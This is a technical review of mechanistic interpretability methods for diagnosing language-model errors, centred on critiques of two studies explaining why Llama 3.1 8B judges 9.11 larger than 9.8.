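# Diagnosing Model Errors with Partial Circuit Explanations: The Documented Cases

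## Partial circuit explanations and how they are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by how its internal parts work. Much of this work is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a particular behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the behaviour is a mistake, such as a language model's output that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, researchers can use the circuit to diagnose it by locating places in the model where the wrong answer arose and, with luck, places where an engineer could correct it.

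Such diagnoses nearly always rely on partial explanations, which identify some of the parts that cause an output and leave the rest of the computation unexplained. For example, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the answer, Austin, to 257 of the model's internal units and based their explanation on 23 units that had especially meaningful descriptions. How far such an explanation can be trusted depends on how it was tested.

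### From running state to next token

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for each token that might come next. It first turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms what has gathered at each position. Neither overwrites the vector. Both add their output to it:

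r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the running state after layer i (the residual stream), a(i) is the attention output and m(i) is the feed-forward output. After the last layer, the model converts the running state into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax, an exponential function, then rescales the logits into probabilities.

Because the running state is a sum, a researcher can measure how much each term contributed to the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend measuring this contribution using the difference between the logits for the correct answer and a particular wrong answer. Apart from a normalisation step, a component that adds 1 to this difference adds 1 regardless of what the other components do. Probabilities are less convenient because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability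 by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

### Neurons, features and attribution graphs

A neuron is a single unit in one of the feed-forward layers. Its activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to the current input, and it adds a fixed vector to the running state in proportion to that activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to use in explanations. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept across many neurons.

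Hence the interest in features. A feature is a learned direction in a model's activations that tends to respond to one recognisable concept, and researchers train auxiliary networks to find such directions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a few active features out of many, then rebuilds the vector from them. A transcoder imitates a whole feed-forward layer, taking the layer's input and approximating its output, again by way of a few active features. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write the transcoder in two lines:

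z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

The first line computes the feature activations z from the input x (ReLU sets negative values to zero), and the second adds up the features' output vectors. The copy is imperfect, and its reconstruction error is e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x), where MLP(x) is the real layer's output.

Researchers disagree about whether features are worth using instead of neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an influential Anthropic study, found that transcoder features substantially outperformed raw neurons on all its measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison only switched off weakly active neurons and did not run the full tracing method on neurons. In their experiments on subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour, and using neurons introduces no reconstruction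 error. The cases in this field use both features and neurons.

An attribution graph is a map, for one prompt, of which features influenced which others and the output. Each edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation. The edges into a feature then add up exactly to its input. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They can usually discard nine nodes in ten while the share of influence that the graph accounts for falls by about a fifth.

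To make the sums exact, they hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt. The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to features for the letter B but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of attention patterns to these graphs, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that traces the causes of attention without a transcoder.

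Reconstruction error also leaves part of the computation unexplained. It appears in the graph as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. The researchers' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had a normalised error of 21.7%. When they gave that model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace where the refusal came from. The graph also omits inactive features by default, even when their inactivity matters, as when a feature for "can't answer" fails to activate and the model makes up a reply.

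With the error nodes included, the linearised model behind the graph reproduces the real model's output on that prompt exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that the two respond alike to changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the linearised model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects agreed fairly well one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compounded with each further layer.

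### Estimating a part's contribution

Attribution is an estimate of how much one internal part contributed to one output. The simplest version, for a neuron n and an output token y, multiplies the neuron's activation by a gradient:

attribution(n) = a_n × ∂ log p(y) / ∂ a_n

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 and the derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to that activation is 0.3. The attribution is their product, 0.6, so setting the neuron to zero should lower the log-probability by 0.6, which would cut the token's probability to about 55% of its original value. The method is appealing because it is fast, since a single backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every neuron.

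The true effect can be quite different from the estimate, because a derivative describes small changes and zeroing a neuron is a large one. The problem is clearest when the model is confident. Suppose a model gives a wrong token a probability of 99%, and one neuron adds 5 to that token's logit. At that probability, the log-probability hardly changes with the logit (the slope is 1 − p, here 0.01), so the neuron's attribution is only 0.05. But removing the neuron would lower the probability to 40%, a fall of 0.9 in log-probability, which is eighteen times the estimate. Measuring a logit difference instead of the log-probability avoids this saturation. Another remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between a baseline activation and the actual one. Arora and colleagues used ten such points and still got better results from a different method that needs one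 pass through a linearised copy of the model.

Removing a part may also change how the rest of the network behaves. Some attention heads act as backups, compensating when the usual head is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a part with a direct contribution of 0.6 would cause a fall of only 0.18. Attribution scores are best treated as a shortlist, and researchers then have to intervene on the model to see which candidates matter.

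### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. The average is somewhat safer, since zero has no special meaning inside a network and may put the model in a state it never reaches on real text.

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. A researcher might run the model on "The Louvre is in", save the activations, and then run it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one layer's output with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that layer carries information about the landmark. The method only detects differences between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about places, so it misses the parts of the model that handle English or geography in general.

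Copying a part's activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore correct behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary for that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not fix the output, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If the output needs only one of them, restoring A is enough and corrupting A changes nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result, that in some cases in an idealised model, patching any single part flips the decision but ablating any single part does not. The strength of a patch depends on how much a part's activation differs between the two runs, while the strength of an ablation depends on how large the original activation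 was. Neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions.

Steering raises or lowers chosen activations while the model runs, to change its output. The simplest form multiplies an activation by a factor α, so that α = 0 ablates the part and α = 2 doubles its influence. Arora and colleagues did this to one neuron that responds to the word "is" in phrases about state capitals. On a set of 50 questions like the one about Dallas, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Ameisen and colleagues often use α = −1, which reverses a feature's effect. Steering this strongly shows what a part can do, but it is weaker evidence of what the part did in the original run.

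### Controls

A model's answer may change after an intervention for reasons unrelated to the proposed explanation. Switching off any fifty neurons could disrupt a model, so an ablation needs a comparison with switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts, preferably from the same layers and with similar activations. Steering needs a comparison with unrelated concepts. If raising a feature for musical instruments by the same amount also fixes an arithmetic error, the original feature's label doesn't explain the correction. A patching experiment can include a similar comparison, using activations from a prompt on another subject.

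All three methods need held-out inputs, meaning inputs that were not used to choose the parts. Arora and colleagues selected their subject–verb circuits on 300 pairs of sentences and scored them on 40 others from the same templates. This guards against choosing circuits that fit the first 300 pairs only by chance, but it doesn't show how the circuits perform on sentences of another form.

Finally, damage to a model's other abilities can be mistaken for a repair. A model that makes an error usually gives the wrong answer a high logit. Any intervention that harms the model indiscriminately will make its logits more even and lower that one, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference then improves although the model is no better at the task. Checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately catches some of these cases, and running unrelated benchmarks catches more. Hu,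 Ward and colleagues (2026) give a good example of the second check in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They trained small transcoders on the difference between a mathematics model and a version with further training in step-by-step reasoning, and linked 2.4% of the resulting features to hesitation words such as "wait". Removing these features shortened responses by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. When the team suppressed the same features in the reasoning model itself, responses again became shorter, but accuracy fell slightly.

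Even with every control in place, the choice of measure affects the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the metric and the method of corrupting the prompt, and found that these choices alone could lead to very different conclusions about which parts of a model matter.

### Faithfulness, and where it stops

Faithfulness is the share of a model's behaviour that a proposed circuit reproduces when the researcher ablates the rest:

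faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The metric m might be a logit difference. Its value is m(M) in the full model, m(C) when only the circuit C is left running, and m(∅) when everything is ablated.

For a mistake, a natural choice of m is the margin by which the wrong answer beats the right one. Suppose that on the prompts where researchers found the circuit, this margin is 5.0 in the full model, 1.0 with everything ablated and 4.6 with the circuit alone. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.6 / 4.0, or 90%. Suppose also that on another kind of prompt the model makes the same error with a margin of 4.0, and the margin with everything ablated is again 1.0, but the circuit alone gives only 2.2. Its faithfulness on those prompts is 1.2 / 3.0, or 40%.

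The explanation is partial even at 90%, since a tenth of the effect depends on parts outside the circuit. The fall to 40% shows that it is also distribution-bound, meaning the evidence supports it only for the kind of inputs on which researchers found and tested it. On the new prompts, most of the error comes from outside the circuit. A high score can also overstate how complete a circuit is on the original kind of inputs. Some parts of the model work against the answer, so a circuit that leaves them out may appear to recover the full effect with only half of the parts that produce it. Arora and colleagues therefore also ablate the circuit and keep everything else, to measure how much of the behaviour survives, which should ideally be none.

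A robustness guarantee would replace the sample of prompts with a proof or bound over a specified range of inputs or changes to them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define one version. A circuit is input-robust if, for every input z in a region Z, its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for all z in Z

Here f_C is the circuit, with the other parts held at fixed values, and f_G is the full network. The region might contain every image within a small distance of a given image. The team joined circuit and network into one larger network with a shared input and used a verification program to bound the gap between the two outputs. Of the circuits they had found by ordinary sampling, between 9.5% and 46.5%, depending on the dataset, stayed within the chosen tolerance across the region. All of their certified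 circuits did so, and these were only slightly larger. On one of the four datasets, the certified search took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a fraction of a second for sampling. These were small image classifiers, and the team concede that verification methods remain limited for state-of-the-art models. A proof covers only the chosen region and tolerance, and it does not certify a researcher's verbal description of the circuit.

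### Three claims about an error

People who say they have found the cause of a model's error may mean that a part of the model contributed to it, that changing the part repairs it, or that nothing else causes it. A part can contribute to an error even if changing that part alone doesn't repair it. Suppose the wrong answer leads the right one by 1.0 in logits, and three neurons each add 0.6 to that lead. Zeroing any one of them leaves a lead of 0.4, so the error remains, but zeroing two repairs it. Changing a part can also repair an error that has other causes. Suppose two neurons each add 1.5 to a lead of 1.0, while other parts reduce it. Zeroing either neuron repairs the error, so a researcher who tested only one could easily mistake it for the sole cause.

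The easiest claim to establish is that a part contributes to an error. Ablating or patching the part on the failing prompt is enough, if the effect is clearly larger than that of doing the same to random parts. A claim of repair needs tests on held-out errors and a check for damage. It can be true even of a part that had no role in the error, because enough steering towards the right answer will outweigh the wrong one while the original mechanism keeps running. To show that nothing else causes the error, researchers would have to remove the named parts, find that the error disappears, and rule out both backups and alternative routes. This is hard but possible on a fixed set of prompts, while extending the claim to untested inputs would require a guarantee that covers them.

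## Spurious associations behind the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In October 2024, the non-profit research lab Transluce released Monitor, a tool for inspecting and editing the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of Meta's small open model. One of the lab's demonstrations examined a well-known mistake, in which the model often answers 9.11 when a user asks whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. In their write-up, *Monitor*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) linked the mistake to neurons that respond to Bible verses. When they switched those neurons off, the model made about half as many errors on a large set of similar questions.

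A model that treated 9.11 and 9.8 as verse references might rank 9.11 higher, because chapter 9, verse 11 comes after chapter 9, verse 8. This association would be spurious because it would affect the answer despite having no bearing on the question.

### From a wrong answer to 500 neurons

Monitor relies on a written description of every neuron in the model's feed-forward layers, 458,752 in all. Choi, Huang and colleagues produced these descriptions for about $21,000 (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). For each neuron, they searched a large body of chat and web text for the passages that activated it most strongly, marked the words responsible, and had a language model propose 25 descriptions. Another model then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on held-out passages, and they kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real values.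 For one neuron in the last layer, a candidate about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one listing word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

By this measure the descriptions are slightly better than a human expert's, averaging 0.61 against 0.55 on 100 randomly chosen neurons. But a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activity, and the team had trained the scoring model on descriptions of the same kind. With a general-purpose model as the scorer, the averages fell to 0.38 for these descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The descriptions also cover only a neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues noticed that the neurons with the highest attribution on a prompt are sometimes only moderately active on it, and the descriptions may not fit activations in that range.

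With the neuron descriptions in place, Meng and colleagues computed each neuron's attribution to the word "larger" in the model's incorrect answer, since that word determines whether a sentence like "9.11 is larger than 9.8" is true. An automated component called an AI linter then grouped the neurons by description and picked out clusters that looked irrelevant to the question. One cluster concerned the attacks of September 11, which Americans write as 9/11. Another concerned gravity, presumably because falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared. A third concerned Bible verses.

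To act on a cluster, a user of Monitor types in a concept, and the tool finds the neurons whose descriptions match it best. Meng and colleagues set the 500 best matches, about 0.1% of the model's neurons, to zero. Because they chose these neurons by description and not by attribution, the 500 could include many that had no effect on the failing question and leave out others that contributed to the error but had different descriptions.

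### The test on 1,280 questions

One corrected answer would prove little, so the team built a test of 1,280 questions. Each question compared two numbers, X.Y and X.Z, where X ran from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13. That makes 320 pairs, from 1.6 and 1.10 up to 20.9 and 20.13. The team asked the model about each pair in two wordings and in both orders.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy | Original errors removed | Original errors remaining |
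|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | – | 100% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% | −2% to 4% | 96% to 102% |
| Bible neurons | 76% | 47% | 53% |
| Combined set | 79% (figure) or 77% (text) | 53% or 49% | 47% or 51% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies. Zeroing the Bible neurons cut the error rate from 45% to 24%, or from 576 errors to about 307, which is a little under half of the errors. The net reduction is about 269, but the intervention may have corrected more answers than that and made some previously right answers wrong. For the combined set of neurons, the team's figure and text differ by two percentage points, but about half of the errors remained by either number.

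Chance does not plausibly explain the gain of 21 percentage points. If the 1,280 questions were independent, the sampling error would be about 1.4 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the questions are repetitive, with only 16 combinations of digits after the decimal point. Even so, zeroing random neurons never raised accuracy above 57%.

The starting accuracy of 55% is odd. A model that guessed would score 50%, as would one that always chose the first number, because the team asked every question in both orders. Llama may therefore compare these numbers correctly about half the time, or it may not compare them at all on many questions. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility, because some of the models tested there tended to pick the second number when comparing numbers in different notations. Separate accuracies for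 the two orders would show whether Llama also favored one position, and whether zeroing the Bible neurons reduced that preference.

The test also helps rank the three clusters. An association with September 11 applies most directly to the number 9.11, which appears in only 16 of the 1,280 questions. The number 9.8 also appears in 16, and 28 questions, or about 2%, contain at least one of the two. Unless the neurons for September 11 and gravity also respond to many other numbers, they can't explain much of a 45% error rate. Verse references could apply more widely, because many books of the Bible have a verse for most of the numbers in the test. A general association with calendar dates could also affect many questions, since X is a possible month in 60% of them.

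The experiment supports the claim that the Bible neurons contribute to the error. The evidence that zeroing them repairs it supports a weaker claim, since the repair works only about half the time. The experiment does not show that these neurons are the only cause. More than half of the errors remain after the intervention, so the model must have other ways of reaching the wrong answer, or other neurons that carry the same association under different descriptions.

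### Distraction, mixed roles and reused examples

Meng and colleagues raise several doubts about their own explanation. The most important is that the Bible neurons may matter only because their activity interferes with the model's numerical comparison. On this view, the comparison is fragile, and any strong but irrelevant activity can disrupt it. Zeroing the Bible neurons would then help by removing the interference, and the order of verses would be irrelevant.

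The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule out the distraction account. Most neurons in a random draw from 458,752 probably hardly respond to a question about decimals, and zeroing a neuron that is already near zero changes very little. Unless the team matched the random neurons for activity, the comparison shows only that the Bible neurons matter more than mostly inactive ones. A better comparison would use neurons that are just as active on these questions and have attributions of similar size, but whose descriptions have nothing to do with ordered references. If zeroing those neurons also raised accuracy to about 76%, the distraction account would look right. If accuracy stayed near 55%, the verse account would be much stronger.

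Some independent evidence suggests that a model may represent the right order internally and still give the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, simple classifiers trained on models' internal activations compared numbers more accurately than the models did in their answers. The error could therefore come from interference late in the computation, whether from verse order or general distraction. But those experiments compared numbers written in different notations, so they are only indirect evidence about 9.8 and 9.11.

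The team's second reason for doubt is that many neurons have several roles. A neuron with the description "Bible verses" might also respond to section numbers, sports scores or decimals in general. Choi and colleagues report that some of the neurons with "bible" descriptions were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Zeroing 500 such neurons removes everything they do, so the improvement could come from a role that their descriptions omit. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these neurons contribute to the error than that associations with the Bible do.

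The linter also produced a cluster about climbing, which the team considered irrelevant. On the scale that most American climbers use, a route graded 5.11 is harder than one graded 5.8. This may explain the cluster, but a high attribution and a readable label can also occur together by accident, and people can easily find a reason for almost any label after seeing it.

Finally, the team tested the association on the same examples in which they discovered it. This is less serious than it would be if they had fitted a circuit to the test questions neuron by neuron, because they chose the 500 neurons by their descriptions. But they chose the concept after seeing which clusters appeared. Fixing the concept in advance and testing it on a new set of numbers would remove the problem with little extra work.

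### A bias in the test set

A further objection, original to this report, is that the number with one digit after the decimal point is the larger in all 320 pairs. Y is between 6 and 9, so X.Y is at least X.6, while Z is between 10 and 13, so X.Z is at most X.13. A model could therefore answer all 1,280 questions correctly by choosing the shorter number and ignoring its value.

An intervention that only biased the model towards shorter numbers would therefore raise its score. Suppose that the original model chose the shorter number 55% of the time, and that zeroing the Bible neurons raised this to 76%, regardless of which number was larger. This would produce exactly the result that Meng and colleagues found. On pairs where the longer number is larger, such as 9.8 and 9.85, the model's accuracy would fall from 45% to 24%. Its average accuracy over the two kinds of pair would stay at 50%,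 so it would be no better at comparing decimals.

Such a bias could easily arise if neurons that respond to verse numbers also strengthen the model's response to a two-digit number after a separator. Zeroing them would then make the model less likely to choose the longer number, even when it is larger. Alternatively, the neurons may represent verse order, and zeroing them may help the model compare values. In either case, the score on these 1,280 questions would rise.

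Pairs like 9.8 and 9.85 separate them, as the following table shows for four simple ways of answering.

| Way of answering | 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 and 9.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the decimals by value | Right | Right |
| Choose the shorter number | Right | Wrong |
| Compare the digits after the point as whole numbers | Wrong | Right |
| Choose the number that comes first | Right in one order | Right in one order |

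Only a comparison by value gets both pairs right in both orders. The original model may already do well on 9.8 and 9.85, because 85 is larger than 8 and the usual mistake gives the correct answer. If setting the Bible neurons to zero kept accuracy high on pairs like this one while raising it on the original pairs, the repair would be real. If accuracy on the new pairs fell by about as much as accuracy on the original pairs rose, the intervention would have replaced one bias with another. A smaller fall would suggest a mixture of the two.

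This control requires only a few hundred more questions and no new method. The main follow-up study of the same error also lacks it. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) attributes the mistake to a group of attention heads and tests that explanation on five pairs of decimals. In all five, the shorter number is again the larger.

### The digits after the point as whole numbers

The most common explanation of the error is based on tokenization, not on associations with the Bible or dates. A model may split 9.11 into the tokens "9", "." and "11". If it then compares only the last token of each number, it wrongly concludes that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 because 11 is larger than 8. Ni (2026) describes the mistake this way in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey of basic numerical errors, using 9.11 and 9.9 as the example.

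*Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an answer by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, that compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. The model writes that the parts before the decimal point are equal, that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8, and that 9.11 is therefore larger. A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of its internal computation, but this answer shows that the mistaken comparison can appear explicitly in step-by-step reasoning and go uncorrected.

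This explanation and the one from Transluce are compatible. In Bible references, dates and software versions, the digits after a separator form a whole number, so 11 comes after 8. A model that has seen many such references has learned a rule that is correct for them but wrongly applies it to decimals. The Bible neurons could be part of the mechanism that selects the wrong rule. If so, zeroing them would make the model less likely to treat 9.11 as a reference, and the split into tokens would make the wrong rule easy to apply.

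Tokens alone don't explain the pattern of errors, though. Sandoval tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 8.7 and 8.12 in a format that reliably produced the mistake on 9.8 and 9.11, and the model answered correctly. It was also right about 3.4 and 3.25. A model that always compared the digits after the point as whole numbers would have failed on both pairs, since 12 is larger than 7 and 25 is larger than 4. Such a model would also have scored zero in Transluce's test, where the accuracy was 55%.

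The token explanation also leads to a doubtful remedy. Ni recommends tokenisers that split numbers into fixed groups of up to three digits, as Llama 3's does, and considers the benefit for comparing numbers fairly robust. But Llama 3.1 made the mistake in Transluce's test, and this kind of tokeniser keeps "11" as one token, which the faulty comparison of 11 with 8 depends on.

### Letter counting, and attempts to follow up

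The only other reported repair of this type with Monitor is an anecdote in a reader's comment on Transluce's launch letter. The reader asked Llama how many times the letter R occurs in "berry", and the model answered zero. The reader found clusters about currency and Indian cities in Monitor and suppressed those neurons, after which the model correctly answered two. "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, so the association makes sense, and the reader noted the similarity to the decimal case. But the reader reported no tests on other words. The reader also reported no comparison with other neurons, so suppressing an unrelated cluster might also have produced the correct answer.

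No later study appears to have repeated the 1,280-question test. Sandoval came closest, using Monitor's code to list neurons that respond to "9.11" in two prompt formats. Llama usually gives the wrong answer in one format and the right answer in the other. The neurons behaved similarly in both, and the most active had an activation of 1.68 in the successful format and 1.80 in the failing one. Sandoval also tried to repair the error by steering eight neurons towards their values in the successful format, but this failed completely. This failure has little bearing on Transluce's result, because Sandoval chose the eight neurons for their activity in the failing format, while Transluce chose 500 by their descriptions.

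Sandoval describes the original finding as a 21% reduction in the error rate, but accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, which is a 47% reduction in errors. Steinhardt's abstract for a 2024 workshop talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, overstates the finding by presenting Monitor as a way to understand why language models often make this mistake. The evidence covers only one model with 8 billion parameters, and about half of its errors.

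It is hard to establish how common the mistake is now. Sandoval reports error rates of 70% for Llama 3.1 70B, 25% for Mistral 7B and 5% for a small Gemma model, all in their instruction-tuned versions. These figures call for caution because Sandoval says they come from running one prompt ten times per model, which can only give multiples of 10%, not 25% or 5%. Both these figures and the Qwen2.5 answer also come from older open models.

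Ni's August 2026 survey still lists the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 among the frequent errors of state-of-the-art systems. Ni also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a range of basic numerical tasks, including comparing decimals. Claude Opus 4.6 maintained at least 90% accuracy on much longer decimals than the other two models did. But Ni reports these results by task and number of digits, so they don't establish whether any of the three would still judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9.

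## A second explanation of the same comparison error

In August 2025, Sandoval, a professor at New York University, posted a preprint with a different diagnosis of the same error in the same model. Sandoval attributes the error to the attention heads in layer 10 of the model's 32 layers, and reports that copying activity from a successful run into eight of those heads corrects the answer every time. That would be a far better repair than zeroing the Bible-verse neurons, which removed about half of the errors. But the evidence for it is much weaker, and several of the preprint's claims contradict each other.

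### One question in three formats

Sandoval asked the model "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. The simple format adds the word "Answer:" after the question. The question-and-answer format puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" on a new line after it. The chat format wraps the question in the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. The model was wrong in 0% of runs in the simple format and 100% in the question-and-answer format. For the chat format, the preprint gives 95% in one place and 100% in another.

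A right answer in one format suggests that the model can compare these two numbers and that something in the other formats interferes. However, Sandoval reports no runs with 9.11 first, so the model may have chosen whichever number came first when the prompt ended in "Answer:".

It is also unclear which prompt format works. In an appendix, the "good" prompt, which reliably produces the right answer, is the question with "Q:" before it and "A:" after it. According to the main text, that format always fails. The two versions differ at most by a line break, so either the appendix is wrong or the line break determines whether the model answers correctly. If the line break matters that much, the finding would have little to do with question-and-answer prompts in general.

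Other evidence suggests that such prompts don't usually prevent a correct comparison. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* also used a "Q:" and "A:" prompt, with one worked example, on several models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A footnote reports 100% accuracy when both numbers were in the same notation. The worked example may have helped, and the pairs may not have included any as hard as 9.8 and 9.11.

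To find where the successful and failing runs diverge, Sandoval used the logit lens, which converts the running state after each layer into next-token scores as if that layer were the last. At layer 25, the token "9" had a probability of 22.2% in the simple format (58.5% according to a figure) and 0.3% in the question-and-answer format, where the most probable token was "both". Sandoval treats "9" as the start of the correct answer, 9.8, but 9.11 also starts with "9", so the measurement shows only whether the model is about to begin with a number. A better test would compare the scores for "8" and "11" after the model has written "9.".

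### Copying the attention at layer 10

Sandoval first tried to repair the error by copying a layer's complete output from the successful run into the failing one. At every layer tried between 20 and 30, the model produced gibberish, such as strings of slashes and "php". Sandoval's explanation is that the two formats use incompatible internal representations.

Misaligned tokens could produce the same result. The question-and-answer prompt begins with "Q:", so each word of the question comes later than it does in the simple prompt. According to the appendix, the code copies activations position by position until the shorter prompt ends. Unless it also corrects for the shift, it replaces one token's activations with those of a different token, perhaps a digit's with a decimal point's. This could garble the output even if both formats used the same representations.

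Copying only the attention output worked better. At layers 6 to 9, the model kept making the mistake or gave ambiguous answers. At layer 10, it answered correctly in all 1,000 runs, and from layer 11 on it made the mistake again. Copying in the other direction, from the failing run into the successful one, produced the mistake every time.

The preprint is inconsistent about what this patch copied. The main text describes the attention heads' outputs, while the appendix specifies their attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. A head's output contains information from those earlier positions, which could include the answer. Copying the weights would change only how much the head draws on each position, though this could still direct the model towards the first number.

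Sandoval also reports that replacing less than 60% of the attention pattern never worked and that replacing 60% or more always did. A university notice, NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, misreports this threshold as a "60% accuracy improvement". It also claims that the repair does not affect overall performance, but the preprint reports no tests of the patched model on other tasks.

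### A thousand runs of one prompt

The 1,000 successful runs amount to one observation because Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always outputs the highest-scoring token. The same prompt with the same patch should therefore give the same answer each time, apart from rare differences caused by rounding in the hardware. The 95% error rate in the chat format is puzzling for the same reason, since a single prompt should fail either always or never.

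The preprint nevertheless gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the repair. This matches a standard calculation for n independent successes, in which the lower limit L satisfies

Lⁿ = 0.05

With n = 1,000, L is 0.997. With n = 1, it is 0.05, so the interval runs from 5% to 100%.

Only other questions can narrow that range, and Sandoval tried four more pairs of numbers.

| Pair | Answer in question-and-answer format | Result of the patch |
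|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Repaired |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Not applicable |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Not applicable |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Not applicable |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Not repaired |

The model made the mistake on two of the five pairs, and the patch repaired one of them. According to the text, however, the patch works whenever the error occurs and succeeds on 80% of the pairs. Four of the five pairs are listed as successes in an appendix, apparently including the three that the model already answered correctly.

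Tokenisation is unlikely to explain why the patch failed on 10.9 and 10.11, although Sandoval suggests that the model splits two-digit numbers into tokens differently. Llama's tokeniser keeps up to three digits together, so 10 is one token just as 9 is, and the two failing pairs split in the same way.

### Even and odd heads

Sandoval claims in the preprint that only even-numbered heads compare numbers. He reports that patching any eight of the 16 even heads in layer 10 repairs the error, that patching seven or fewer never does, and that no combination of odd heads works. But the introduction has the repair needing all 32 heads. One figure shows a 100% success rate for each even head by itself, while a table shows 0% for a single head.

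A head's number should have no meaning, because the attention output is a sum over heads:

a = Σ O_h z_h

Here z_h is the information that head h gathers, and O_h is the matrix that writes it into the running state. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping two heads along with all their weights doesn't change the model's outputs.

Llama 3.1 8B restricts such exchanges because its 32 heads form eight groups of four, and the heads in a group share keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head can find and read. Heads can still change places within a group. Swapping head 0 with head 1, head 2 with head 3 and so on gives every even-numbered head an odd number. The resulting model computes the same function, but the odd heads would now be the ones that compare numbers.

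Training could still have put the useful heads in even positions by chance. The heads' initial weights are random and training treats the heads in a group alike, so each order within a group is equally likely. If 16 heads can compare numbers, with two in each group, the chance that both occupy the even positions is 1 in 6 for one group and (1/6)⁸, or about 1 in 1.7 million, for all eight. An indexing mistake in the code that selects heads is a more likely explanation. Reordering the heads and repeating the experiment would test this. If the even positions still worked, the pattern would have come from the code.

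The search Sandoval describes is also implausibly large. Sandoval claims to have tested every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, which makes 131,070 combinations and about 6.6 million runs. Elsewhere, Sandoval mentions "more than 3,000" trials in total and a computing time of four to five hours. To complete 6.6 million runs in five hours, the model would have had to produce more than 360 answers a second, but according to the appendix it processed one prompt at a time. If the experiment covered only a sample of combinations, the word "any" is an extrapolation.

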